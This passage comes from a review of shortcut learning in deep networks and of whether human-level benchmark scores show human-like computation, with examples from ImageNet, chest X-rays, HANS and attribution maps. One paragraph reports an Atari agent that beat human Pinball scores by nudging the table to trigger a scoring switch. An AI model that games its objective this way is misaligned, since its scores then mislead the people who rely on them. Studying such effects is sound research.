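# Does better performance mean human-like computation? Shortcuts, feature use and errors in deep networks compared with people

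## What would it mean for a network to compute like a person?

A deep neural network is a computer program made of many layers of simple units, joined by adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers give the network a large collection of examples, called a training set, instead of writing the rules it follows. An algorithm then adjusts the weights until the network's answers come close to the right ones. Engineers measure the network's accuracy on a test set of examples kept out of training. Both sets usually come from the same source, in which case the test data are called in-distribution. Test data that differ systematically from the training data are called out-of-distribution.

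Convolutional networks, the older of the two main designs for vision, slide the same small pattern detectors across the whole image, and later layers combine the results into larger patterns. Vision transformers cut the image into patches and use a mechanism called attention to combine information from patches anywhere in the image. Vision-language models learn from images together with text. Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text.

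Deep networks now equal or beat people on many tests. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that 111 vision networks scored within the human range on a test of object recognition and four scored above it. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports results on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. OpenAI's o3 solved 77% of the puzzles when given them as text, while people who saw them as pictures solved 73%. Developers have since released newer models.

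### The inference from accuracy

Many people conclude from such results that the networks work as we do. In the parity form of this inference, they conclude that a network that recognises objects as well as people do also recognises them in the same way. In the progress form, they conclude that networks become more human-like inside as their accuracy rises. The progress form could be true even if the parity form is false, since networks might be approaching human computation while still being far from it.

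Both forms have had serious defenders. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Firestone (2020) collected published claims that deep networks resemble human brains and can explain many aspects of human cognition. The progress form drew support from early findings that more accurate networks also predicted the responses of monkey neurons better. Linsley and colleagues describe the resulting hope that engineers' improvements to the networks would bring an understanding of biological vision as a by-product, but they argue that this approach no longer works.

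### What counts as human accuracy

The parity form needs a human score for the network to equal, which is harder to obtain than it sounds. The best-known case is ImageNet, a collection of photographs whose standard test has 1,000 classes, including 118 breeds of dog. For years the usual human figure was the 5.1% error rate reported in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). It came from one annotator, who labelled 1,500 images. A second annotator had an error rate of 12.0%.

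Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, spent a year on a better measurement of accuracy. Under the original labels, each image has only one right answer, although a photograph of a desk may also show a laptop and a mouse. The older scoring method of allowing five guesses is too generous, because ImageNet has five classes of turtle and a guesser who sees a turtle can name them all. Three of the researchers therefore reviewed 182,597 predictions that 72 networks had made for about 40,000 images and marked each one right or wrong. About 18% of the images from the original test collection had more than one right label.

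Five of the researchers then trained themselves on the classes and labelled 2,000 images each, at a median of 26 seconds an image. They could consult a guide they had written and 100 sample photographs per class. Half of the images came from ImageNet and half from ImageNetV2, a newer test set. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues had built ImageNetV2 by closely following ImageNet's original procedure (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019).

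On the ImageNet half, the five people scored between 91.9% and 97.3%, and the best network scored 95.5%. On the ImageNetV2 half, each person scored within one percentage point of their ImageNet score, while the best network fell to 89.6%. The people made many of their errors on animals. On the 590 classes of inanimate objects in the original ImageNet test, all five scored at least 97%, compared with 95% for the best network.

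So whether a network has "human-level accuracy" depends on which person took the test and how the researchers scored it, and can also depend on which of two very similar sets of photographs they used. The 111 networks in the later count reached the human range on the relabelled version of the original ImageNet test, so the premise of the parity form now holds on that test. But the labels can favour a network. *From ImageNet to Image Classification*, a 2020 study of the dataset, found that in nearly a third of the images with several objects, the official label did not name the object that human annotators judged to be the main one. Networks still predicted the official label for those images at a high rate. On such images, a network that has learned the dataset's labelling habits can outscore a person who names the main object.

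### Four levels of likeness

If a network and a person score equally well, whether they do the same thing still depends on the level at which one describes them. The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that any information-processing system can be described at three levels, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies his scheme to today's networks. The computational level concerns the problem a system solves and the ideal solution to it. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps the system uses to approximate that solution. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out the steps. Marr's own example was a cash register. At the computational level it does arithmetic, which explains why the order of the items doesn't change the total but not how the machine adds.

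*Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (2020) labels the middle level "algorithmic or representational". Algorithm and representation need to be separated here, because two systems can pick out the same information from the input but use it differently. Splitting the middle level in two gives four levels.

| Level | Two systems are alike if they | Marr's level |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | give the same output for the same input | computational |
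| Features | rely on the same properties of the input, such as an outline, a texture or a word | algorithmic |
| Procedure | take similar steps from those features to the answer | algorithmic |
| Physical mechanism | carry out the steps with similar parts | implementation |

The top row corresponds only roughly to Marr's computational level. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing AI consciousness, equates that level with the mapping from inputs to outputs. The fuller definition also includes the goal, which two systems may pursue with different success. A test score covers less than either definition because it measures performance only on the inputs in the test.

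Here, a network computes like a person if it reaches an answer from the same features and by a similar procedure as people do. It does not need a similar physical mechanism. *From cacophony to hierarchy* lists a Python program on a laptop and a person sorting index cards by hand as different physical realisations of algorithms, and both could follow the same sorting method. Two systems that apply the same steps to the same features will give the same answers, but the same answers can also come from different steps and features.

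### The cow on the sand

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses a thought experiment for a related purpose. In a simplified version, every cow in a collection of photographs stands on grass and every camel stands on sand. One classifier (a program that sorts inputs into classes) sorts the photographs by the animal. Another ignores the animal and sorts them by the ground, labelling green ground "cow" and beige ground "camel".

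| Photograph | Classifier that uses the animal | Classifier that uses the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | cow | cow |
| Camel on sand | camel | camel |
| Cow on sand | cow | camel |
| Camel on grass | camel | cow |

Both score 100% in training and on any test set from the same source, however large, because such a set contains only the kinds of photograph in the top two rows. They give different answers for a cow on sand or a camel on grass. Using the animal is the intended rule, the one the designers meant the task to require. Using the ground is a shortcut, a rule that works on the usual test data but fails when an accidental regularity in those data is absent.

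Differences between real image collections can sometimes reveal a shortcut. In the original version of the example, cows stand in green pastures in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another. The ground rule would then recognise 80% of the cows in one set and 90% in the other, while the animal rule would recognise them all, and the uneven score would be a warning. However, Arjovsky and colleagues point out that researchers usually pool and shuffle the data before dividing them into training and test sets. If the two countries supplied equal numbers of pictures, the ground rule would then recognise about 85% of the cows in both the training and test sets, so the scores would no longer reveal the problem.

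The example also applies to the progress form. Suppose a crude version of the ground classifier mistakes dry grass for sand and scores 90%. Its designers improve it until it can distinguish every kind of grass from every kind of sand. This raises its score to 100% but brings it no closer to using the cow to classify the image.

The image of a cow on sand does not settle everything either. A classifier that gets it right might use the animal's outline, or only the pattern of its hide. Each new kind of test image rules out some of the possible computations, and a defender of either form of the claim can answer that a hard and varied enough test would rule out nearly all except the human one. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many different computations can reach a given score, and whether the human one is among those that training is likely to find.

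### Performance and competence

Long before deep networks existed, psychologists followed the linguist Noam Chomsky in distinguishing performance, the score a system gets on a test, from competence, the underlying ability the test is meant to measure. Good performance and competence can each occur without the other. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, give the example of a student who passes by cheating and another who knows the material but fails from nerves. Because saying that a network "knows" something may assume too much, they define competence for machines as the computational capacity to meet the standard of success on a task under ideal conditions.

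Millière and Buckner (2024) argue in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* that a test made for people is valid only given background assumptions about how people's minds work. We have good grounds for making those assumptions about another person, but we need separate evidence for a network, because it may reach the same score by quite different means.

A network can be competent at a task without computing as people do. One that had memorised a giant table of sums would not be competent at addition, because it could not work out a sum missing from the table. But one that had learned a general method of adding would be competent even if people never add that way, and the difference would not be a fault. Millière and Rathkopf describe the refusal to call such a network competent as "mechanistic chauvinism", and they are right that it is a mistake.

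Test scores can understate a model's abilities as easily as they overstate them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a language model's score can depend on the format of the prompt or on limits on its output, and that a model unable to answer a question in the required form may still assign higher probability to the right completion. In the puzzle study above, Beger and colleagues found that accuracy overstated models' grasp of the intended concepts when the puzzles were presented as text, and understated the same models' grasp when the puzzles were presented as pictures.

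### Fair comparisons

Developmental psychologists have long studied subjects who cannot show what they know. Babies drop their toys as if unaware of gravity, yet they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats without support. Firestone argues that researchers should take the same care with machines, and sets out three conditions for a "species-fair" comparison. A single experiment need not meet all three.

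One condition for comparing a machine with a person is to give the machine human limits. Changes to an image that are too small for a person to notice can make a network call a cat a dog. The network receives every pixel exactly, while a person looks through an eye, so these errors don't prove the deep difference that many researchers took them to show. When Elsayed and colleagues placed a model of the retina in front of several networks, fooling them took larger changes, and these made the cat look like a dog to people too, at least at a brief glance. Giving machines human limits also helps avoid overrating them, since programs that beat champions at video games have often had a complete view of the map and faster reactions than any person.

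Researchers can also do the reverse and give people the machine's limits. A network trained on ImageNet must choose one of its 1,000 labels, even for a pattern of meaningless bars and swirls. Some networks label one such pattern "crossword puzzle", while a person would describe the bars. When Zhou and Firestone gave people a short list of ImageNet labels, people chose the same label as the network more often than chance would predict.

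Sometimes it is unfair to test people and networks under identical conditions, and each needs a version of the task that suits it. Ullman and colleagues had found that people can recognise an object from a small patch of a picture, but their accuracy drops sharply once the patch shrinks past a critical size, while the accuracy of networks declines gradually. But they had used patches that worked for people. When Funke and colleagues let a network select its own patches, its accuracy dropped just as sharply. The network still needed different patches from people, so a difference in features remained, but the broader claim that the two recognise objects by different processes had lost its support.

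The human standard used in these comparisons can also be wrong. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an inflated view of our own, and *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* finds this bias in common criticisms of deep networks. Firestone adds that a small child, despite having a human brain, would almost certainly do badly on a benchmark that scores networks by how closely they behave like adults.

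If any failure can be put down to an obstacle to performance, no failure will ever count as evidence against a network. Millière and Buckner therefore ask for independent evidence of the obstacle, though they note that psychologists rarely supply it even for people. Firestone's conditions can also confirm a difference between networks and people. Kim, Ricci and Serre trained nine convolutional networks on simple line drawings. The networks easily learned to judge whether one shape enclosed another, but stayed at or near chance when they had to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one problem of this sort, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. Firestone checked the result against his conditions and found no such obstacle. People were already ahead, so imposing human limits on the networks would not have helped them.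 People and networks chose between the same two labels, and nothing evident in the drawings favoured people.

That is good evidence about those nine networks, but it may not extend to every network of their kind. Kim and colleagues took it to reveal a fundamental weakness of feedforward networks, in which signals pass only from input towards output. In *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) warn against assuming that a mechanism sufficient for a task is also necessary for it. Their own experiments on visual reasoning suggest that feedback may not be necessary where earlier researchers thought it was.

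## Why do networks learn shortcuts?

A high score does not show whether a network classifies photographs by the cow or by the ground. Training still produces one particular rule, which is often a shortcut. This happens partly because several rules fit the data and partly because of the way networks learn.

### Nested sets of rules

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sort decision rules into nested sets. The largest set contains every possible rule, including useless ones. Within it are the rules that give the right answers on the training set. Some of these overfit, meaning they depend on accidents of the training examples and fail on new ones. A smaller set contains the rules that also pass an in-distribution test. It includes both the shortcuts and the intended rule, but only the intended rule keeps working when the data change.

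To demonstrate this, the researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons. Every star in the training pictures appeared at the top right or bottom left, and every moon at the top left or bottom right. The moons were also smaller. The network could therefore use shape, location or the number of white pixels to tell them apart. It did well on new pictures with the same layout, but when the researchers moved the shapes, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned to use location. People usually go by shape, although nothing in the training pictures indicates that shape is the right choice.

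An in-distribution test can expose overfitting because its examples are new. But a shortcut such as location still predicts the correct label in those examples, as the type of ground did for cows and camels, so the test cannot show that a network relies on it.

### Predictivity and availability

When several rules pass the test, whether a network uses a feature depends partly on the feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) and availability (how easily the network can extract it from the input). Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied the two separately in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*.

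The researchers built each artificial example from two numbers, one for a core feature, which the intended rule uses, and one for a shortcut. The sign of the core number matched the label 90% of the time, and the sign of the shortcut number matched it no more often. They multiplied each number by a chosen factor and spread both across an input of 100 values. A larger factor made a feature more available without making it more predictive. After training a network on 3,200 such examples, they checked which feature its answers followed on 900 evenly spaced combinations of the two numbers.

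Both features carried information, so even the best possible classifier would use the shortcut to some extent. Hermann and colleagues therefore defined shortcut bias as the network's use of the shortcut minus that classifier's use of it.

When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was 64 times as available, they relied too much on it even though it predicted the correct class only 85% of the time. This bias was larger in deeper networks. Networks whose layers only computed weighted sums showed little bias, but those with a single hidden layer and a nonlinear step, such as setting negative values to zero (a ReLU), showed a clear bias.

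Hermann and colleagues found similar effects in images. They drew a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, and a standard convolutional network, ResNet-18, relied more on whichever shape was larger. This may help explain why networks so often use backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object does. On pictures of birds against land or water, ResNet-18 used the background more than was justified by how well it predicted the label. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network better at recognising birds in unusual settings.

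Consistency can also make a feature available, even when the feature is tiny. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed a single pixel in every training image of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Within each class, the changed pixel had the same colour and position. ResNet-18 trained on these images scored 15.6% on unaltered test images, compared with 94.0% after normal training, and small vision transformers did almost as badly. The objects were still there to learn from, but the pixel was more consistent within each class than anything else in the images.

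### The neural tangent kernel account

Hermann and colleagues use the neural tangent kernel to explain the effect of the nonlinear step. This kernel is a function that describes how much a training update on one input changes the network's output on another. For extremely wide networks the kernel hardly changes during training, so researchers can calculate what the network will learn by splitting its output into independent patterns, called eigenfunctions, each with a number λ, its eigenvalue. With a squared-error loss, the error in a pattern shrinks in proportion to *e*^(−ηλ*t*), where *t* is training time and η is the learning rate, so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

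In a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear step, Hermann and colleagues proved that availability creates no imbalance between the two features. With ReLUs, the imbalance has the same sign as

*a*₁²μ₁² − *a*₂²μ₂²

where *a* is a feature's availability and μ rises with its predictivity. If two features are equally predictive, the network favours the more available one. A less predictive feature can also win if it is available enough.

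The researchers conclude that the bias is inevitable in such networks. Their proof assumes that examples vary little within each class, and it approximates the ReLU kernel. The imbalance appears only in the ninth derivative of their sensitivity measure, so the theorem is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, dropped the assumption of little variation and found that linear networks can also favour a shortcut if most of the training examples share it. Shortcuts can therefore arise without the nonlinear step, although that step made the problem worse in Hermann's experiments.

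### A worked example

A very small example shows how training determines which rule a model learns. Each label is +1 or −1. The core feature has size 1 and always matches the label's sign. The shortcut has size 5 and matches it 90% of the time. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, and the sign of the sum is its answer. Both weights start at zero.

Training reduces the logistic loss, log(1 + *e*^(−*m*)), where *m* is the output multiplied by the label. Each example pushes on the weights with a strength of 1/(1 + *e*^*m*). This is 0.5 when the output is zero, and close to zero once the model is confidently right. Leaving aside the minus sign, the first gradients are

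- core: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
- shortcut: 0.5 × 5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 2.0

After one step, the shortcut's weight is four times the core feature's. The shortcut itself is five times as large, so it moves the output 20 times as much. The model is now right on 90% of the examples and wrong on the other 10%, where the two features disagree. In general, for a shortcut to dominate at the start of training like this, its size multiplied by the difference between how often it agrees and disagrees with the label must exceed the core feature's size (*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, 2026). Here the product is 5 × 0.8 = 4, and the core feature's size is 1.

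The table shows the model over further steps, with a learning rate of 0.1. The middle columns show how much each feature adds to or subtracts from the output.

| Steps | Core feature | Shortcut | Rule followed on the exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.0 | shortcut |
| 10 | 0.24 | 2.0 | shortcut |
| about 100 | 1.4 | 1.4 | changing over |
| 1,000,000 | 11 | 1.1 | core |

The exceptions correct the model because they keep pushing it away from the shortcut long after the other examples have almost no effect on its weights. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that when a weighted sum can separate the classes, gradient descent on the logistic loss approaches the max-margin solution, which leaves the widest gap between the classes. In this example, that solution gives the shortcut a weight of zero relative to the core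 feature.

So at convergence the model uses only the core feature. It converges very slowly, because the core feature's share grows with the logarithm of the number of steps. After a million steps, the shortcut still counts for a tenth as much as the core feature. The data alone do not determine which rule the model learns, since on the same data it follows the shortcut if training stops after 10 steps and the intended rule if training stops after 200. Soudry and colleagues add that a different training algorithm, such as the widely used Adam, can lead to a different solution.

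This good outcome also depends on the model having only two weights, so that it cannot get the exceptions right without using the core feature. A larger model can memorise them. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) analysed the same two-feature problem and then images of handwritten digits. With the images, the max-margin solution used the shortcut even though the digits fully determined the labels. Fitting many varied images takes large weights, and the weights could stay smaller if the model used the shortcut for most images and fit the few exceptions separately. *Don't blame Dataset Shift!* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that another linear model also used the shortcut for most examples and fit the exceptions separately, even after its training loss had fallen to about one billionth. A network can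 therefore fit its training data almost perfectly, exceptions included, without having learned the intended rule.

### Gradient starvation

During the first ten steps of the worked example, the gradient for the core feature falls from 0.5 to about 0.17, even though the feature itself hasn't changed. The gradient falls because the shortcut already gives the right answer on most examples, so those examples now produce only small gradients for every weight.

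Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues formally defined it in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). Under their definition, one feature starves another if strengthening the first reduces the trained network's response to the second.

They illustrated it with two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. A network with 500 hidden units drew a curved boundary between them, using both horizontal and vertical position. The researchers then moved the crescents slightly apart, so that a straight line could just separate them. The network now used horizontal position almost alone, and its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard remedies for overfitting did not restore the curve. A penalty on large outputs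 did, because the network could no longer keep reducing its loss by producing ever larger outputs from one feature.

Lim and colleagues showed that a network can still rely mainly on a shortcut under a strong version of the penalty, so overconfidence in one feature cannot fully explain why networks learn shortcuts.

### Simplicity bias

Some features also require more complicated rules than others. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to classify with it. A feature that is low for one class and high for the other needs one piece, while a feature on which the classes alternate in seven bands needs several.

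One experiment used images made by stacking two pictures. A handwritten 0 always appeared with a car, and a 1 always appeared with a truck. Four kinds of convolutional network learned to use the digit and ignored the vehicle. Swapping the vehicles at random had no effect on their answers, while swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. The vehicles were learnable, since one of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy when it had only the vehicles to go by.

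Networks can rely on a simpler feature even when this lowers their accuracy. Shah and colleagues trained networks on data with a simple feature that could classify 95% of examples correctly and banded features that could each classify all of them. The networks used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on the test. Networks trained without the simple feature learned the banded features and scored 100%. The shortcut lowered accuracy even on test data from the training distribution, which the usual account of shortcuts does not predict.

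These datasets are artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that earlier researchers had to construct their own features because the field had no general definition of a feature. Studies of more natural data examine the order in which networks learn. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) reviews studies in which networks learned the average of each class before more complicated statistics, and language models learned early in training which words tend to follow which. It also raises the possibility that networks instead favour frequent patterns, and that these happen to be simple in our data.

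A bias towards simplicity is often useful, because it discourages a network from memorising noise. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, describe the trade-off as a cost in bits:

total cost = bits to describe the rule + (number of examples × extra bits per example for its errors)

Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe, plus an extra half bit for each example, while the intended rule takes 1,100 bits and no extra bits per example. The shortcut needs fewer bits in total below 2,000 examples, and the intended rule needs fewer above that.

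The researchers tested the idea on coloured digits. Networks used colour when they had few training images and the digit's shape when they had more. In a second set-up, the images also had small watermarks that were highly predictive but took a lot of memorising. Networks used shape at first and switched to the watermarks as the data grew. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. This result is a problem for the view that networks become more human-like as their accuracy improves. As data and accuracy increase, a network can learn the intended rule and then replace it with one that no person would use.

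*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that shortcut learning has no known general solution, although changing the gradient steps made a network learn complex features in one difficult test.

### Shortcuts in animals and people

Shortcuts are older than neural networks. In 1904 a horse named Hans became famous because it seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with its hoof in response to slight, unconscious movements by its trainer.

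Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by the colour of its walls, which was surprising because rats see colour poorly. The rats were smelling the paint, and they lost the ability once the experimenters controlled for smell. The story comes from a psychologist's personal recollection, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence. Gradient starvation also has a parallel in animal learning, called blocking. An animal that has learned that a flash of light predicts food sometimes fails to learn about a second signal that predicts it equally well.

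Students also learn shortcuts. Educational researchers call memorising facts without understanding them "surface learning", and it can raise marks on a typical multiple-choice exam. Like networks, these students can do well by using a strategy that the test's designers did not intend, and the failure appears only when the questions change.

Taking shortcuts therefore does not distinguish machines from living things. Nor does it support inferring human-like computation from human-level performance, since good performance misled observers about horses and rats, whose brains are far closer to ours than any network is. Geirhos and colleagues advise against crediting a network with a high-level ability when a shortcut would explain its score, and in fairness the same rule should apply to the student.

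Learners still differ in which shortcuts they take. A feature's availability depends on the learner as well as on the input. A rat can smell paint, for example, and the network that sorted stars from moons could easily use location, which would be hard for a convolutional network because its design largely ignores position. People also use context and recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, but they are much better than networks at recognising objects when that context is missing.

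Some of that advantage may come from experience. An adult who sees the stars and moons has spent years learning about shapes, while the network began with random weights. Marty and colleagues suggest that earlier training on varied data makes complex rules easier to learn later. If so, a person and a network that learn in much the same way could still choose different rules from the same pictures.

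## How much benchmark success has turned out to rest on shortcuts?

Nobody has counted how many benchmark results depend on shortcuts. A shortcut stays hidden until someone runs a test on which it gives a different answer from the intended rule. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, is an example. A commission of experts watched him in 1904 and found no trickery, and more questions of the same sort would not have revealed the shortcut. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found it by changing the conditions. Hans answered well when the questioner knew the answer, but failed when the questioner didn't know it or stood out of sight, so the horse must have been relying on cues from the questioner.

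Researchers call it a "Clever Hans effect" when a system gets the right answer for the wrong reason. They have found such effects by testing systems on data from a new source, mapping which parts of an input affect the output, writing counterexamples, and removing the input that a task is supposed to need.

### A change of hospital

*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports how well convolutional networks trained to detect pneumonia did on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a group of hospitals in Indiana. The measure was AUC, the probability that a network ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays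 scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

Much of the higher score could have come from recognising the hospital. About 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of those from the NIH, so ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient does well without any information about the lungs. Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the pneumonia cases and the NIH supplied 80% of the other X-rays. This ranking is therefore correct for 0.91 × 0.80, or 73%, of random pairs of one pneumonia case and one other X-ray. Another 25% are ties between patients of the same hospital, which count half. This gives a score of about 0.86, and Zech and colleagues measured 0.861.

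A network trained to identify the hospital was right on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. It used the metal markers that technicians place beside the patient to show left and right, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. When the researchers tested the pneumonia network on each hospital separately, so that knowing the hospital was no help, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. It had learned something besides the hospital, but much less than one would think from its score of 0.931.

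A lower score at a new hospital can have other causes, such as different patients or labels, and the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia. To vary the shortcut directly, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two.

| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUC, same hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
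|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a better clue to whether a patient had pneumonia, the network scored higher on the benchmark but got worse at detecting pneumonia at other hospitals. This is a clear counterexample to the claim that a network's computation becomes more human-like as its performance improves, at least when performance means accuracy on in-distribution data.

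A more extreme case arose during the COVID-19 pandemic, when several groups reported networks that detected the disease accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that these groups had taken positive and negative X-rays from different sources, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. They trained networks the same way, on 408 COVID-19 X-rays from journal figures and websites and 112,120 older X-rays from the NIH. On X-rays from hospitals in Spain, the networks lost half their predictive performance. Simpler models did no better, nor did networks trained on the Spanish X-rays and tested on the first collection.

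DeGrave and colleagues also swapped the left–right markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. In the pair they show, the new marker on the negative image raised the network's odds of COVID-19 about a millionfold. Only four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had a larger effect. DeGrave told the University of Washington's computer science school (Allen School, 2021) that such models were probably used rarely, if at all, in clinical practice.

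A network that performs well at a new hospital may still be relying on a shortcut, because the same shortcut may work at both hospitals. For example, networks can recognise a patient's sex at a new hospital, and if the disease is more common in one sex everywhere, a network could use the patient's sex instead of signs in the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues found that several such clues also worked at a new hospital, and concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease.

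The shortcut problem depends heavily on how people collect the data. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in a popular COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets assembled by medical professionals.

### Attribution maps and the copyright tag

Testing a model on data from a different source can reveal a problem without identifying its cause. An attribution map, which shows the parts of an input that most affected a decision, can suggest the cause. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, made such maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through a model and divides its output among the pixels so that the shares add up to the output.

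Two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of 9,963 photographs, were both highly accurate on horses. For one of them, maps of the image regions that influenced its answers highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a copyright tag that nobody had noticed. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened this classifier's "horse" answer, and pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

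The classifier that relied on the tag was a Fisher vector model, an older design, though people often tell this story about deep networks. The deep network in the same comparison relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag barely changed its answer. The two systems had similar scores but used different features, and the network's features were closer to a person's.

Lapuschkin and colleagues found a different shortcut in the network when they sorted the maps for whole classes into clusters. The network recognised some aeroplanes by the borders of the image, which the researchers had padded because the network required square inputs. The padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue sky, and changing the padding strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this shortcut when they inspected maps one at a time.

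They also examined networks that played Atari games. One beat human scores at Pinball without using the flippers, by nudging the table so that the ball repeatedly passed over a scoring switch. Another learned to dig tunnels at the corners of the wall in Breakout, as good human players do. An observer could not have told from the scores which network was using a human strategy.

Shortcuts also occur in unsupervised learning, where a network learns from data without labels for any particular task and other systems then build on its representations. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, built a COVID-19 classifier on PubMedCLIP, a network trained on medical images. The classifier scored 88.6% overall, but on X-rays from the more varied of its two sources it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the patients who didn't have it. Maps of the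 image regions PubMedCLIP relied on showed that it treated pairs of X-rays as similar because both had writing on them.

Kauffmann and colleagues call such effects widespread, but the losses they measured on ordinary photographs were moderate. A truck classifier built on CLIP, a general network that matches images with text, relied partly on logos. Its accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when the researchers added a logo to every image, so most of its success did not depend on that shortcut.

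A map shows where the important pixels are but not which of their properties the network uses. The maps in these studies were most useful for finding changes to the image that researchers could test, such as removing the tag.

### Counterexamples in language

Researchers can also start from a suspected shortcut and write examples on which it fails. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen did this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. They suspected that models assumed a sentence implied any other sentence made from its words. This rule gave the right answer for 2,158 examples in MNLI, the standard training collection, and the wrong answer for 261.

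Their test set, HANS, has 30,000 sentence pairs, and the suspected rules fail on half of them. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor" but does not imply it. Two narrower rules apply when the second sentence repeats a continuous run of words, or a complete grammatical part, from the first. The researchers tested four models, including BERT, a leading language model of the time, which scored about 84% on MNLI. All four were nearly always right where the rules worked but mostly scored below 10% where the rules failed, although guessing would have given 50%.

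Scores so far below chance are better evidence of a shortcut than an ordinary drop in accuracy would be, because a model that simply could not tell the sentences apart would have scored closer to 50%. BERT did much better after the researchers added similar examples to its training data, so its design did not prevent it from learning the distinction.

In a follow-up, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, changing only the random elements of training. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the benchmark. On the HANS sentences that swap subject and object, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", they scored between 0% and 66.2%. Networks with the same design, the same training data and almost the same benchmark score had therefore learned very different rules.

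A set of counterexamples tests only for shortcuts its makers have thought of. The sentences in HANS also come from templates, so a model trained on similar sentences might pass by learning the templates.

### Visual questions without images

Researchers can test for shortcuts without knowing what they are by removing the image from a visual question. If a model still answers correctly, it must have used something other than the image. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to leading vision-language models.

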